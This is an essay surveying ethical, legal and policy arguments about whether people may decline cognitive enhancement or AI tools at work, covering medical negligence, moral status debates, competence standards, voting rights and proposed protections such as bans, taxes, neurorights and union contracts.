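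Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that doctors have a duty to use an AI tool only if it has regulatory approval, enough information for them to know what it was built for and where it fails, and endorsement by a body such as NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments. She does not think better average accuracy is enough on its own. A doctor who doesn't use a tool that meets these conditions must explain why, for example because it was unavailable, the patient refused it, or the patient was unlike the people whose data trained it. Berz rules out "mere unease or anecdotal dissatisfaction" as a reason. Presumably, she would not accept an objection of conscience either.

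Other scholars expect a duty sooner. Berz cites a 2019 article by Michael Froomkin and colleagues, who argued that malpractice law will require doctors to use machines in some areas of diagnosis once the machines are demonstrably superior. Berz replies that a system that beats the average doctor may not beat the particular doctor in court, or may do worse for groups missing from its training data, such as ethnic minorities. This is a good reason to excuse a doctor who can show that she outperforms the tool or that it works poorly for her patients, but a weaker reason to excuse other doctors. They have to decide whether to use the tool before they know how a case will turn out, and average results are often the best guide they have.

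The causation problem could still defeat a lawsuit. In the Swedish trial, standard reading caught 73.8% of the cancers that came to light by the next screening, and AI-supported reading caught 80.5%, which reduced the share missed by about a quarter. On those figures alone, a woman whose cancer a radiologist had missed couldn't show that AI would more likely than not have found it.

American courts have had little chance to settle the question. Medical Economics (2025) quotes an executive of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, as saying that no documented US malpractice case had yet centred on AI. She warned that doctors might seem negligent either for not using AI or for relying on it too heavily. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* notes that doctors in the European Union are in principle free to choose their methods, and that no medical standard for using AI has yet developed.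 For now, most doctors who decline AI face more risk from their employer's rules than from the courts.

### The danger of relying on AI

A requirement to use AI can also hurt patients. Sánchez describes experiments in which people read scans much less accurately when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Bad advice still misled doctors who had been trained in AI literacy. Outside researchers tested an AI system that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found it poor at identifying which patients would develop the condition.

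Routine use of AI may also erode skill, even where AI improves results. In a randomised trial, doctors found a precancerous growth in 54.8% of colonoscopies with AI and 40.4% without it. In a separate study, the share of colonoscopies without AI in which doctors found such growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. That study compared two periods without a control group, so something else may explain the drop, but it suggests that practising doctors, not only students, can lose skill. A hospital that requires AI should therefore have its doctors do some work without it, so that they are ready when the system fails.

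It also matters whether a doctor must consult AI or follow it. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Those who had it scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Newer systems have widened the gap on some tests. Berz cites a Microsoft system that solved up to 85% of a set of case studies, while experienced doctors solved less than a quarter as many. Written cases leave out much of what doctors do, such as examining patients and noticing what they haven't said. Still, requiring doctors only to consult GPT-4 might have achieved almost nothing in the trial, while requiring them to follow it would have overridden their judgement in every case.

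Berz thinks doctors should have to follow a recommendation, or justify departing from it, only if they can understand in clinical terms why the system made it. This would leave doctors room to doubt the system, but it could also let them ignore an accurate one because its explanations are poor. Physicians Practice (2026) observes that AI is unlikely to protect doctors from liability. An employer that requires doctors to use AI should accept a share of the blame when the AI is wrong, because the doctors didn't choose the tool.

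### When a requirement is easiest to defend

An employer has the strongest case for requiring enhancement or AI when good trials show a large benefit to other people, the worker runs little risk, no milder measure would do nearly as well, and anyone who refuses can move to another post.

Present evidence does not justify requiring surgeons to take modafinil, because nobody has shown that the drug prevents injuries and hospitals have not exhausted the alternatives. The risk to the worker is enough to rule out requiring amphetamines. Requiring radiologists to use AI in mammography comes much closer to being justified, because the benefit is well documented, even if the effect on deaths is unknown, and the software poses no direct danger to the radiologist's health. Whether milder measures would work depends on how many radiologists refuse. A programme with 30 radiologists can manage if one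 of them declines to use AI, but probably not if 20 do.

How well the offer of another post protects someone who refuses enhancement or AI depends heavily on its terms. If a hospital moved a radiologist from screening to a clinic where she examined patients in person, at the same grade and pay, she would lose little by refusing. If the only vacancy were at the reception desk, the offer would be close to dismissal. A small hospital may have nothing suitable. The law doesn't generally expect employers to create jobs, or to accommodate a religious objection if doing so would cause undue hardship. The hospital can still give her notice and time to look elsewhere.

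The argument from harm doesn't support mandates aimed only at output, such as a quota of prompts for people who sell medical devices. An accountant who works more slowly without AI rarely endangers anyone. She might if, for example, AI were much better at spotting fraud that would wipe out people's pensions, but then her firm would have to show that it was.

A requirement is also fairer to people who knew about it before they chose their career. Someone who starts training as a radiologist in 2027 can expect AI to be part of the job and can choose another specialty. A radiologist who qualified in 2005 made her choice under different rules and may have 15 years left to work. The danger to patients is the same in both cases, which can justify applying the rule to both doctors, but the one who qualified in 2005 has a stronger claim to retraining or a transfer at the hospital's expense.

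## Would unenhanced people keep equal moral and political standing?

A radiologist who loses her job for declining AI can still vote, sign contracts and refuse surgery, and the police must still protect her like anyone else. Some philosophers ask whether people who decline enhancement would keep this equal standing if most others became far more able than any human today.

Unenhanced people could become unequal in moral status, in legal and civil rights, or in social respect. Moral status is how much a being counts in its own right, which affects, for example, how strong a reason someone would need to justify killing it. Most people think a person has a higher moral status than a sheep. Legal and civil rights include the right to vote, to make contracts and to decide on one's own medical treatment. Social respect is how people treat someone in daily life, such as whether colleagues listen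 to them in a meeting. People can have one of these without the others. A ten-year-old has the same moral status as her parents but can't vote. A man with a learning disability may have the right to vote and still find that, when he goes shopping with his sister, shop assistants speak only to her.

No cognitive enhancement on sale today could plausibly change anyone's moral status. Today's drugs produce small gains, and people already differ in cognitive ability by far more without anyone having a lower moral status. The debate is about much larger changes, mostly through genetic engineering, that nobody yet knows how to make.

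### Buchanan's single threshold

Allen Buchanan argued in "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (2009) that even very large enhancements would probably not change moral status. On the Kantian view he prefers, a person is a being that can act on reasons, hold others accountable and be held accountable. Anyone who can do this has the full moral status of a person, and being better at it does not raise that status. Legal adulthood works similarly, since a 40-year-old is no more an adult in law than a 19-year-old.

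Most people already think that a judge who reasons superbly has no stronger right to life than a man who makes one foolish decision after another. Buchanan concludes that improving someone's reasoning would produce an enhanced person, not a new kind of being with higher moral status. He adds that nobody has described what a being would need to reach a higher status. He admits that this may only show a lack of imagination, but thinks the burden of proof lies with those who believe there is one.

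### Could anyone count for more than a person?

In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) questions whether persons are strictly inviolable. Most people accept that killing one innocent person could be justified if nothing else would stop the murder of an enormous number of others. He argues that they therefore believe, in effect, that anyone may be sacrificed for a strong enough reason, and that the reason must be far stronger for a person than for an animal. If protection against being sacrificed comes in degrees, some beings could have more of it than we do.

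McMahan imagines "supra-persons", whose mental capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He supposes everyone agrees that killing one innocent person is permissible only to save about 1,000 others from murder. He then finds it plausible that killing one ordinary person might be permissible to save 950 supra-persons, or even 900, and that killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000.

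The example doesn't clearly show a difference in status, because McMahan also assumes that supra-persons live longer and have a greater capacity for well-being. If ordinary people would each lose 40 years by dying and supra-persons 44, saving 909 supra-persons would save about as many years of life as saving 1,000 ordinary people. The lower number could reflect how much each supra-person would lose. But few people think that killing a 70-year-old is easier to justify than killing a 20-year-old, although the younger victim loses more. If remaining years don't affect anyone's protection now, a supporter of Buchanan can ask why they should do so once supra-persons exist.

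McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about enhancements that merely improve abilities we already have. But human self-consciousness seems to have emerged from gradual refinement of capacities found in animals, and further refinement might produce something equally new. Supra-persons, he suggests, might have free will in a strong sense that many philosophers think humans lack. Or they might directly experience other people's mental states while still reflecting on them from their own point of view, which could make them better moral agents than empathy makes us. He grants that these speculations prove nothing, but finds the idea of a single threshold with all of us above it "too congenial to be true".

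Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, uses a distinction that he credits to Thomas Douglas. No improvement above a strong threshold changes moral status, whereas very large improvements above a weak threshold might, though moderate ones don't. Agar compares a weak threshold to a language school that sorts students of Spanish into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Intermediate students all get the same lessons despite varying a good deal in ability, but a student who improves enough moves up. If personhood is a weak threshold, all human beings today could have equal moral status even though a far more able being would have higher status.

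Agar replies that we shouldn't expect to be able to describe a moral status higher than our own. If such a status depended on some form of reasoning, anyone who really understood that reasoning could do it, at least haltingly, and would then have the status too. We might still infer that such a status exists. Rocks have no moral weight, sheep have some and persons have more, and since reasoning could improve without limit, Agar thinks the series is unlikely to stop with us.

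Agar's series has only three steps, and the first is having no moral status. That leaves one real comparison, between sheep and persons, which Buchanan explains just as well by saying that persons can be accountable and sheep can't. Agar also argues that we should defer to sincere beings of superior intellect about whether they have a higher status, as a weak student of mathematics defers to a strong one. But enhanced people would be judging their own privileges, whereas a mathematician gains nothing from a theorem being true. Sincere people have also often been wrong about being superior to others.

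Some philosophers think Buchanan's view leads to the conclusion he wants to avoid. Terrill argues in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* that anyone who bases moral status on respect for such capacities must accept a higher threshold for radically enhanced people. Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, raises the possibility that radical enhancement might instead lower someone's status.

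### Would it be wrong to create such beings?

Agar calls beings with a higher moral status than ours "post-persons" and thinks it would be wrong to create them, even if they always behaved morally. He worries that it would be morally permissible for them to treat us worse. He distinguishes supreme emergencies, in which a sacrifice prevents a great harm, from supreme opportunities, in which it secures a great benefit. Doctors may not perform lethal experiments on people to find a cure for others, even a very valuable one, but many people think doctors may perform such experiments on monkeys. Post-persons might be entitled to use ordinary people in the same way, and we would make good experimental subjects because we are closely related to them biologically.

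Whether post-persons may use people in experiments like these depends on why such experiments are wrong. One explanation is that people can reason about how to act, which they could still do after post-persons arrived. The other is that people have the highest moral status of anyone involved, which they would then lose. Agar prefers the second because we already sacrifice beings of lower status to benefit those of higher status, as when we feed carrots to rabbits or experiment on monkeys. But monkeys neither have the highest status nor reason about morality as people do, so both explanations fit our treatment of them. Someone who accepts the first can grant that post-persons would have a higher status than people and still deny that they may experiment on us.

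The size of the difference in moral status would matter too. Agar expects it to be large, because the gaps between rocks, sheep and persons are large. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* defends the view that crossing a threshold changes moral status moderately rather than radically. On that view, a second threshold might affect only the rare emergencies that McMahan describes.

Agar doubts that ordinary people would get enough in return for their greater exposure to harm. Monkeys have contributed to Parkinson's research, but no hospital would give a monkey an expensive new therapy while human patients were waiting. He concludes that we should avoid any degree of cognitive enhancement that risks creating post-persons, since nobody is obliged to create them.

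Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, objects that Agar's comparison between how we treat animals and how post-persons would treat us ignores his own assumption that post-persons would always act morally. We make animals worse off partly by mistreating them. To know how we would fare under post-persons, Agar would have to ask how animals would fare if people gave them everything morality requires, which might include compensation.

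Douglas also thinks the harm could be justified even if nobody compensated for it. He imagines a world with all of today's species except humans, and an observer who can decide whether to add them. Adding humans would make life worse for the other animals, but it isn't obviously wrong, because humans can have rich and fulfilling lives. The same could be true of adding post-persons. And if existing people became post-persons, they would be better protected from being sacrificed.

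These last two benefits go to other people. Like the applicant in the earlier example whose rivals took a drug, someone who declined enhancement could complain that the winners' gains don't help her unless they share them. But the complaint is uncertain, because it holds only if a higher moral status is possible, the difference in status is large, and enhanced people are permitted to exploit it. For the foreseeable future, unenhanced people have more reason to worry about their legal rights, which a majority could reduce without settling any of these questions.

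### Could the majority raise the bar for competence?

Most societies let ordinary adults run their own lives but limit the choices of people with serious cognitive impairments. A court may, for example, appoint someone to manage their money or decide on their medical treatment. Defenders of these limits say they protect people from harm through decisions they can't understand. In "Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement" (2009), the philosopher Daniel Wikler asks what would happen if most people became as superior to today's normal adult as that adult is to someone whom courts now judge incompetent. He tentatively concludes that in some circumstances the enhanced might be justified in restricting the rest for their own good, and might even have a duty to do so.

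The answer depends on whether competence is judged against other people or against a fixed minimum. Suppose ordinary adults misunderstand something important in a surgical consent form 5 times in 100, people with advanced dementia 60 times in 100, and enhanced people once in 100.

A hospital using a relative standard might accept a patient's consent if the patient made no more than three times as many mistakes about the consent form as most people do. If most people make 5 mistakes in 100 today, the limit would be 15, and ordinary adults would pass. If most people were enhanced and made only 1 mistake in 100, the limit would fall to 3, and unenhanced adults would fail even though they understood the form as well as before. Under a fixed standard of, say, 10 mistakes in 100, they would keep the right to decide.

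A fixed standard of competence protects unenhanced people only if the consent form stays the same. Enhanced doctors might offer treatments with 40 interacting risks, which enhanced patients could weigh in a few minutes. If ordinary adults misunderstood the new form 30 times in 100, they would fail even the fixed standard. Similarly, a borrower who understands a fixed-rate loan might not understand one whose rate depends on a dozen financial indexes. On Buchanan's account, people can become disabled because society demands more of them, and they can become incompetent in the same way.

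The hospital could still help ordinary adults understand. If a nurse went through a two-page summary with each patient and mistakes fell to 8 in 100, they would pass again. Hospitals already face this problem on a smaller scale. In 2003 Michael Paasche-Orlow and colleagues found that the model consent forms of American medical schools required, on average, more than a tenth-grade reading level, though about half of American adults read at an eighth-grade level or below. The obvious remedy was to write better forms, and hardly anyone concluded that half the population should lose the right to consent to surgery.

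English law already contains several of the protections that unenhanced people would need. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, doctors and courts must presume that an adult can make a decision until someone shows otherwise. They must take all practicable steps to help, such as using simple language, and can't treat a person as incapable just for making an unwise choice. They judge each decision separately, so someone who can't manage an investment portfolio may still be able to refuse an operation. Incapacity must also result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, so having an ordinary mind would not count unless doctors came to see ordinary minds as impaired.

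A liberal can also object to Wikler that once people can run their own lives, others have no authority to override them, however much more intelligent those others are. A doctor who knows that smoking will probably kill a patient may not confiscate his cigarettes. Many decisions also depend on values as much as on reasoning. An enhanced surgeon may predict far better than her patient how long he will live after an operation, but she has no special insight into whether he would accept two years of pain for five more years of life.

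However, ordinary adults already accept some limits based on expertise. They can't buy most antibiotics without a prescription, and American securities law keeps most people out of many private share offerings unless they are wealthy, have a high income or hold certain professional qualifications. So an enhanced society could reasonably reserve a few dangerous decisions for people able to understand them. It would matter whether unenhanced people could qualify. If anyone could sign a complex contract after passing a test on it, the law would judge each person's own understanding, whereas a law that let only enhanced people sign would presume that no unenhanced person could ever understand the contract.

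### What makes people equal?

Under both Buchanan's threshold and Wikler's fixed standard, differences above a minimum don't affect a person's standing. Critics find it odd that, if reasoning is what makes people matter, more of it doesn't make them matter more.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that people are owed equal justice because they can form a view of what makes their life good and have a sense of justice. He called this a range property and illustrated it with a circle. Points inside the circle vary in how far they are from the centre, but all of them are equally inside it. In the same way, people differ in their sense of justice, but everyone who has it to the required minimum has the same claim to equal liberty.

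Rawls holds that everyone with a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and a plan of life has equal standing, just as all points inside a circle are equally inside it. On this view, unenhanced people would keep equal standing even if others' abilities grew, and the minimum doesn't require quick thinking. But the comparison doesn't explain why nobody should raise the minimum. An enhanced majority might agree that everyone who meets the minimum is equal, and then set it high enough to exclude unenhanced people.

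In "Respect and the Basis of Equality" (2011), the political philosopher Ian Carter argued that respecting people as agents means treating them as opaque. Once they clearly have the minimum capacity for agency, nobody should look inside them to measure how well they reason or control themselves. Doing so would violate their dignity, much as stripping them in public would. Equality follows because a government that refuses to measure these capacities has no basis for ranking its citizens.

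Carter's argument protects unenhanced people more than Rawls's does. Under it, a government could not keep cognitive scores on its citizens, or give people who decline enhancement a different passport or a separate queue. Officials who could see that someone was unenhanced would have to disregard it. But opacity doesn't suit every relationship. A doctor sometimes has to assess whether a patient understands a decision, and a flying school must find out whether a student can land a plane. So Carter's argument protects the radiologist strongly as a citizen but much less at work, where her employer has a good reason to test how many cancers she finds.

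The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson starts from relationships instead of capacities. In "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999), she argued that egalitarians should aim to end oppression and create a community in which people stand as equals. Such a community would guarantee citizens what they need to avoid being dominated and to take part in the economy and democratic government.

Elizabeth Anderson's view is the most useful of the three for people who decline enhancement, because she rejects the idea that people forfeit equal standing by choosing badly. She criticises theories that would leave an uninsured driver to die at the roadside because the accident was his own fault. By the same reasoning, people who chose not to be enhanced could end up poorer than others, but not so poor or dependent that others could order them about. Anderson doesn't promise equal incomes, and most people who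 can work would have to do so to get their share.

She also objects to help that treats its recipients as inferior, even if it is generous. She imagines a State Equality Board that sends people compensation along with letters explaining that they are ugly or untalented. An enhanced majority could make the same mistake by paying unenhanced people a pension on the grounds that nobody needed their opinions or work. Redesigning a consent form so that they could use it would treat them with more respect.

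### Votes and juries

The idea that ability should affect political power is old. In 1861 John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for educated people, and until 1950 many British graduates could vote both where they lived and in a separate university constituency. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that universal suffrage is unjust because citizens have a right that only competent people exercise political power over them. He thinks that in most cases only citizens with enough political competence should vote. He admits that this restriction is open to reasonable objections but considers it less unjust than universal suffrage.

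Arguments for a voter competence test often begin with juries. Practical Ethics' *Who Should be Allowed to Vote?* describes three juries that convict a defendant. One paid no attention to the trial, one relied on wishful thinking or conspiracy theories, and one was prejudiced against her because she was Romanian. The paper argues that none of them would have legitimate authority over her, and it extends the same principle to voters.

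The fault in each case is inattention, irrationality or prejudice. An unenhanced juror can avoid all three by listening to the evidence and weighing it fairly, and high intelligence does not stop a juror from despising Romanians. So even if Brennan is right, his argument would exclude unenhanced citizens only if politics became too complex for people of ordinary ability to follow, which is the problem Wikler raises.

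Excluding unenhanced people from voting would also remove their main protection. Suppose a town of 1,000 voters, 100 of them unenhanced, holds a referendum on whether to keep publishing its rules in plain language. The enhanced voters oppose it by 460 to 440, because it costs money and few of them need it. If all 100 unenhanced citizens vote in favour, the measure passes by 540 to 460. If a competence test excludes them, the measure fails, the town's rules become harder for them to understand, and they become more likely to fail the next test.

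Recent history points the other way, with several countries adapting their voting procedures to the voters. In 2006 Britain abolished the common-law rule that could bar people from voting because of their mental state, and in 2018 Spain restored the vote to about 100,000 people with intellectual disabilities. India gave every adult citizen the vote in 1950, when fewer than one in five people could read, and printed party symbols on ballot papers so that everybody could use them. Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more broadly optimistic, arguing in *Liberalism Forever* that democratic government of market economies is the best way to handle a far future that includes transformative AI. They think writers who predict permanent catastrophe underestimate how well liberal institutions have avoided predicted crises in the past.

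Juries are a harder case because a juror's decision can send someone else to prison. In 1986 a British committee chaired by Lord Roskill proposed replacing juries in complex fraud trials with a judge and two specially qualified lay members. Parliament kept juries when it reformed fraud trials the following year. If most people were enhanced, lawyers might present every case at a level unenhanced jurors couldn't follow. A defendant could then reasonably object to being judged by people who hadn't understood the evidence.

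If a defendant is unenhanced, a jury made up entirely of enhanced people might overestimate what he could have foreseen and convict him of negligence for a mistake any ordinary person could make. American courts already require that jury pools represent a fair cross-section of the community. This would be a reason to include unenhanced jurors and to make lawyers explain the evidence to them, even if it lengthened the trial.

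### Being heard

Unenhanced people can keep the vote but lose any real influence. Jurors might politely ignore the one unenhanced member, and a council might stop replying to letters that its staff found naive. Gyngell and Easteal (2014), in *Cognitive diversity and moral enhancement*, expect people to enhance different abilities and some not to enhance at all. They think this greater variety could benefit society but also cause harm as people become more different from one another, so they recommend pursuing moral enhancement alongside cognitive enhancement. But people who decline cognitive enhancement may not want moral enhancement either, and could then seem morally worse than others as well as slower.

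Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, considers how an enhanced elite and an underclass of ordinary people could develop even in a decent liberal democracy, through social distrust, cognitive biases and resistance to knowledge. If enhanced people came to assume that anyone who declined was biased or distrustful, they might dismiss decliners without listening to them. Some decliners may be badly informed, but others would notice things that everyone else had missed, such as the worker in Pasquale's argument whose unease about a project has not been medicated away.

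Institutions can give people reasons to listen to those who are unenhanced, though no law can make them listen. A council can publish its plans early enough for an unaided reader to respond, and answer objections on their merits. A jury foreman can ask each member to speak before anyone votes. Elizabeth Anderson's idea of equality covers these practices as well as rights, because someone whose arguments never get a reply isn't an equal in public life.

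### Does AI raise the same problem?

Nearly all of this debate concerns changes to the body or brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the same focus in the literature on enhancement generally, although external tools raise moral concerns of their own. An AI assistant can greatly increase an accountant's output, but her own ability to reason, plan and take responsibility stays the same. If moral status depends on a being's own capacities, using AI doesn't raise it. Regular use may weaken some skills, as the study of doctors' colonoscopies suggested, but hardly anyone would say that this lowered the doctors' moral status.

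One possible objection draws on "The Extended Mind" (1998), in which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of someone's mind if he relies on it as others rely on memory. If an AI assistant were part of its user's mind in this way, her own capacities might have grown after all. On Buchanan's view this wouldn't affect her status, because she was already above the threshold. On Agar's view, large enough growth might raise her status, but she would then lose the higher status whenever the service went down, which is hard to believe.

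Wikler's problem carries over to AI because it depends on what people can do in practice. If banks wrote contracts assuming that every customer's AI assistant would read them, an unaided customer might understand no more than an unenhanced one would in Wikler's future. She would be as competent as ever but unable to make an informed choice. The Mental Capacity Act's requirement of practicable help suggests that a fair response would be to give her a version she can understand unaided. Treating her as incompetent would be a mistake, since her mind hasn't changed, and so would treating her refusal of the assistant as proof of poor judgement.

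AI also threatens the opacity that Carter values, and it exposes people who use it more than people who decline it. In an article published by Microsoft, the legal scholar Nita Farahany argues that theories of liberty have assumed that people control their own brains and mental experiences, and that generative AI challenges this assumption. An AI assistant's records show which questions a citizen couldn't answer alone and how often she changed her mind. A government that obtained these records could rank its citizens' reasoning without testing them. Someone who declined AI would leave no such record, but officials might still draw conclusions from its absence.

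## Which protections have been proposed, and what would each cost?

People who decline AI can lose their jobs to colleagues who use it, even if they keep all their civil rights. Some proposed protections try to reduce how many people use a technology or how much they gain from it, through bans, taxes, collective refusal or limits on working hours. Others leave users alone and protect people who decline, either by giving them rights over their own minds and bodies or by securing their work and income. Reducing use relieves more of the competitive pressure, but it also burdens users more.

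### Bans

Erler asks why the freedom of people who don't want to enhance should count for more than the freedom of people who do. He also expects people to get around a ban by buying on the black market, faking the symptoms of a disorder or finding a sympathetic doctor. Evidence from Germany supports this prediction. *Autonomy and justice in neuroethics of cognitive enhancement* (Dubljević, 2014) reports that possessing methylphenidate there without a prescription can bring up to three years in prison. Yet according to a health insurer's 2009 report, people without any diagnosis used 12.6% of the drug.

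A ban works only if the risk of getting caught outweighs the gain. In the earlier example of ten applicants for five posts worth 100 each, a lone user of the strong drug could expect 90 and an abstainer 50. If a user who got caught lost the post and was still 10 worse off from the drug, the ban would have to catch more than two in five users to make abstaining the better choice. Adding a fine of 100 would lower that threshold to one in five. *Cognitive Enhancement, Rational Choice and Justification* (Dubljević, 2012) concludes that neither prohibition nor a free market would be effective or justified.

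A ban can benefit even the people it restricts, which is the best answer to Erler's question about freedom. When a drug only changes who wins, all ten applicants do better if nobody takes it than if everybody does. Sport and competitive gaming both rely on this reasoning. In 2015 the tournament organiser ESL began testing players for stimulants after one admitted that his team had taken Adderall.

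A ban doesn't work for a technology that also produces something worth having. Banning AI from accountancy would protect accountants who decline to use it, but it would make everyone's accounts slower and more expensive to prepare. A ban makes much more sense in an exam or a contest, where the organisers can supervise people and little is lost if they work unaided.

### Taxes and licences

In *Prohibition or Coffee Shops* (2013), Dubljević describes an "Economic Disincentives Model" that would let healthy adults buy some enhancers but make it costly and inconvenient. Buyers would have to pay for a course on the drug's effects, pass an exam, take out extra insurance and have a medical test every year. The state would limit manufacturers' profits and add taxes, then spend the money on education and medical care for the worst-off. He would allow only slow-release methylphenidate on these terms,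 and prohibit enhancement use of amphetamine and fast-acting methylphenidate. *The implications of Methylphenidate use by healthy medical students and doctors* proposes a similar scheme for South Africa, with a corporate tax to counter coercion.

Dubljević thinks users of enhancers would accept lessons, tests, insurance and taxes because drivers already do. He also cites Norway, where heavy taxes and a ban on displaying tobacco helped cut smoking from about half the population in 1973 to 19% in 2010. But he concedes the comparison is imperfect, because smoking doesn't help anyone get a job.

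Erler objects that people would treat the tax as an investment. If the state taxed the applicants' drug at 45, someone whose rivals all abstained would have no reason to buy it, since she would end up with 45 instead of 50. But if four rivals had already bought it, she would end up with 45 by buying and only 17 by abstaining. A tax high enough to deter everyone might leave the drug to the wealthy. Dubljević replies that the state could adjust the price, and that many Norwegian smokers are poor even though tobacco is taxed at 200%. But a tax that poor people can afford probably won't deter anyone who expects a promotion.

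Dubljević also argues that the scheme is fair to people who want the drug, because without it everyone takes the drug and nobody gains an advantage, whereas the scheme lets them pay for one. But this would disadvantage people who decline. He thinks the advantage would be too small to matter, because users give up money and health to get it, but an employer choosing between two applicants has no reason to care what either gave up.

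The best answer to Erler is that a tax can help decliners even if it deters nobody, as long as they get some of the money. In the version of the example where the drug also made the posts more valuable, a tax of 6 on each of the nine users would raise enough to cover the declining applicant's loss. Dubljević, however, would spend the money on other things.

An AI tax would be easier to collect than a drug tax because a few companies sell most AI access. But firms could avoid it by running freely downloadable models on their own machines.

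### Collective refusal

Forlini and Racine, and later Vincent and Jane, suggest that people could resist together by not using enhancers while they still have the choice. Erler doubts that enough people would join, partly because people want others, such as their doctors, to work better too.

Such an agreement tends to break down, because each of the ten applicants would gain by secretly taking the drug while the others abstained. Nobody can see who has taken a pill, so suspicion alone could end the agreement.

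The best protection is to make promises to abstain binding. Students could sign a pledge and forfeit marks if they broke it, though the university would still have to catch them. AI use is easier to detect at work, because company accounts record it. Unions can also negotiate a rule for everyone, so that nobody has to rely on colleagues' restraint, but this works only where the union is strong. A firm whose staff refuse AI may also lose clients to one whose staff use it.

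### Limits on working hours

A limit on working hours reduces the reward for taking some drugs. If nobody may work more than 48 hours a week, a pill that lets people stay awake for 20 hours a day won't help them much at work. Erler would use such a limit to deal with his imagined pill for people who work 120 hours a week.

But a limit on working hours doesn't address the expectation that people use safe tools to get more done in the same time, which Erler does not consider oppressive. It may even make things harder for someone who declines AI. The accountant who completes 25 accounts a month while her colleagues complete 40 with AI would need to work 64 hours a week to match their output in a 40-hour week. Under a 48-hour limit, she could complete 30 accounts a month.

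The limit still has some value for her, because it stops her employer from expecting 64 hours. It is also fairly easy to enforce if employers keep records of working hours, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that member states must require them to. Exceptions are its weak point. In the United Kingdom, individual workers can opt out of the 48-hour limit, and once enough people in an office have done so, the others may feel they have to.

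### Rights over one's own mind and body

In 2017 the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed new human rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Cognitive liberty covers the freedom to use technology that acts on the brain and protection from being forced to use it. Borbón Rodríguez, Borbón Rodríguez and León Bustamante (2021), in *Neuroderecho al acceso equitativo a tecnologías de mejora*, point out that Ienca and Andorno don't consider these rights absolute. Society might, for example, override mental integrity to treat persistent violent offenders.

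Erler doesn't think cognitive liberty justifies protection from indirect pressure. Computer use and staff training also change how people think, yet few people object that these violate their liberty. He accepts that forcing someone to take a drug would violate it, but someone who takes a drug to keep up with rivals has consented, even if she resents the pressure. The best reply to the comparison with computers is that people can leave a computer at the office, while a drug may still affect them at home. An AI assistant might too, if it has shifted their opinions. This is a reason to protect people from lasting effects on their minds, but not from competition with faster rivals.

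A proposed right to equal access to mental augmentation could make life harder for people who decline it. The NeuroRights Initiative at Columbia University included this right in its list of five in 2019. Borbón Rodríguez and colleagues object that some people would use the technology only to avoid seeming inferior. They also doubt that governments could afford to provide it, and would guarantee equal access only when the technology is used as medical treatment.

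In 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. Under the amendment, science and technology must serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. Legislators must regulate how technology is used on people, "especially protecting brain activity" and the information that comes from it. The amendment doesn't mention employers or competition. Someone whose employer forced a brain device on her would have a strong argument under it, but someone who merely lost a job to a rival with one would not.

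Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment, brought the best-known case under it. He had bought an Emotiv headset, which records electrical activity in the brain, and complained that the American company stored his recordings and that he couldn't get them without paying for a licence. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. Girardi had chosen to use the headset, so the court didn't have to consider what is owed to someone who refuses one.

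UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity or build profiles of them, and calls for explicit consent. It also advises against non-medical use by children and young people, which would include enhancement. A consent requirement can stop an employer from imposing a device, but it doesn't protect an employee who feels pressure to agree because her colleagues already have one.

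Several US states have banned compulsory microchip implants. Wisconsin's 2006 law states that "No person may require an individual to undergo the implanting of a microchip", and sets a penalty of up to $10,000 for each day of violation. The law covers only direct coercion. In 2017 Three Square Market, a Wisconsin company, asked for volunteers to be implanted with chips that opened doors and paid for snacks, and more than half the staff at its headquarters accepted. Because the implants were voluntary, the company didn't break the law.

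California goes further by forbidding anyone to "require, coerce, or compel" another person to have an identification device implanted under the skin. The law defines those words to include making a job or promotion conditional on consent, or using any other means that would make a reasonable person give in. An employer that promoted only staff with chips would probably break this law. But an employee without a chip who lost a promotion because colleagues with chips did better work would have no claim, since nobody had pressured her to get one. These laws cost employers almost nothing, because hardly any want to implant chips in their staff.

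### Contracts and laws on AI at work

The Writers Guild of America, the union for American film and television writers, won one of the clearest protections for people who decline AI after a strike of nearly five months in 2023. Under the resulting contract, a writer could use AI if the company agreed, but "the company can't require the writer to use AI software".

The clause only stops studios from forcing writers to use AI, so a studio could still prefer a writer who works faster with it. But the contract also set a minimum fee for each script, so a studio couldn't use AI's speed to justify paying less than that. Winning these terms cost both sides months of income, and unions with less power may not be able to get them.

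Legislators have focused more on who has the final say over AI's output. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) surveys bills across the United States. The weakest require only some human review, which can become an escape clause for businesses if it is cursory. Stronger ones let workers reject a system's recommendations. The federal Right to Override Act, proposed in 2025, would let healthcare workers override a clinical system when, in their professional judgement, doing so is best for the patient. A 2026 California bill proposed giving workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model.

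The right to override an AI system would let a nurse reject its recommendations, but these bills don't clearly protect her if she refuses to open the software at all. An earlier version of the California infrastructure bill would have done more for people who decline AI, because it banned performance metrics that might push workers into accepting the model's recommendations. The ban would have covered some disguised requirements, such as a target that nobody could meet if they stopped to check the AI's work, but legislators removed it.

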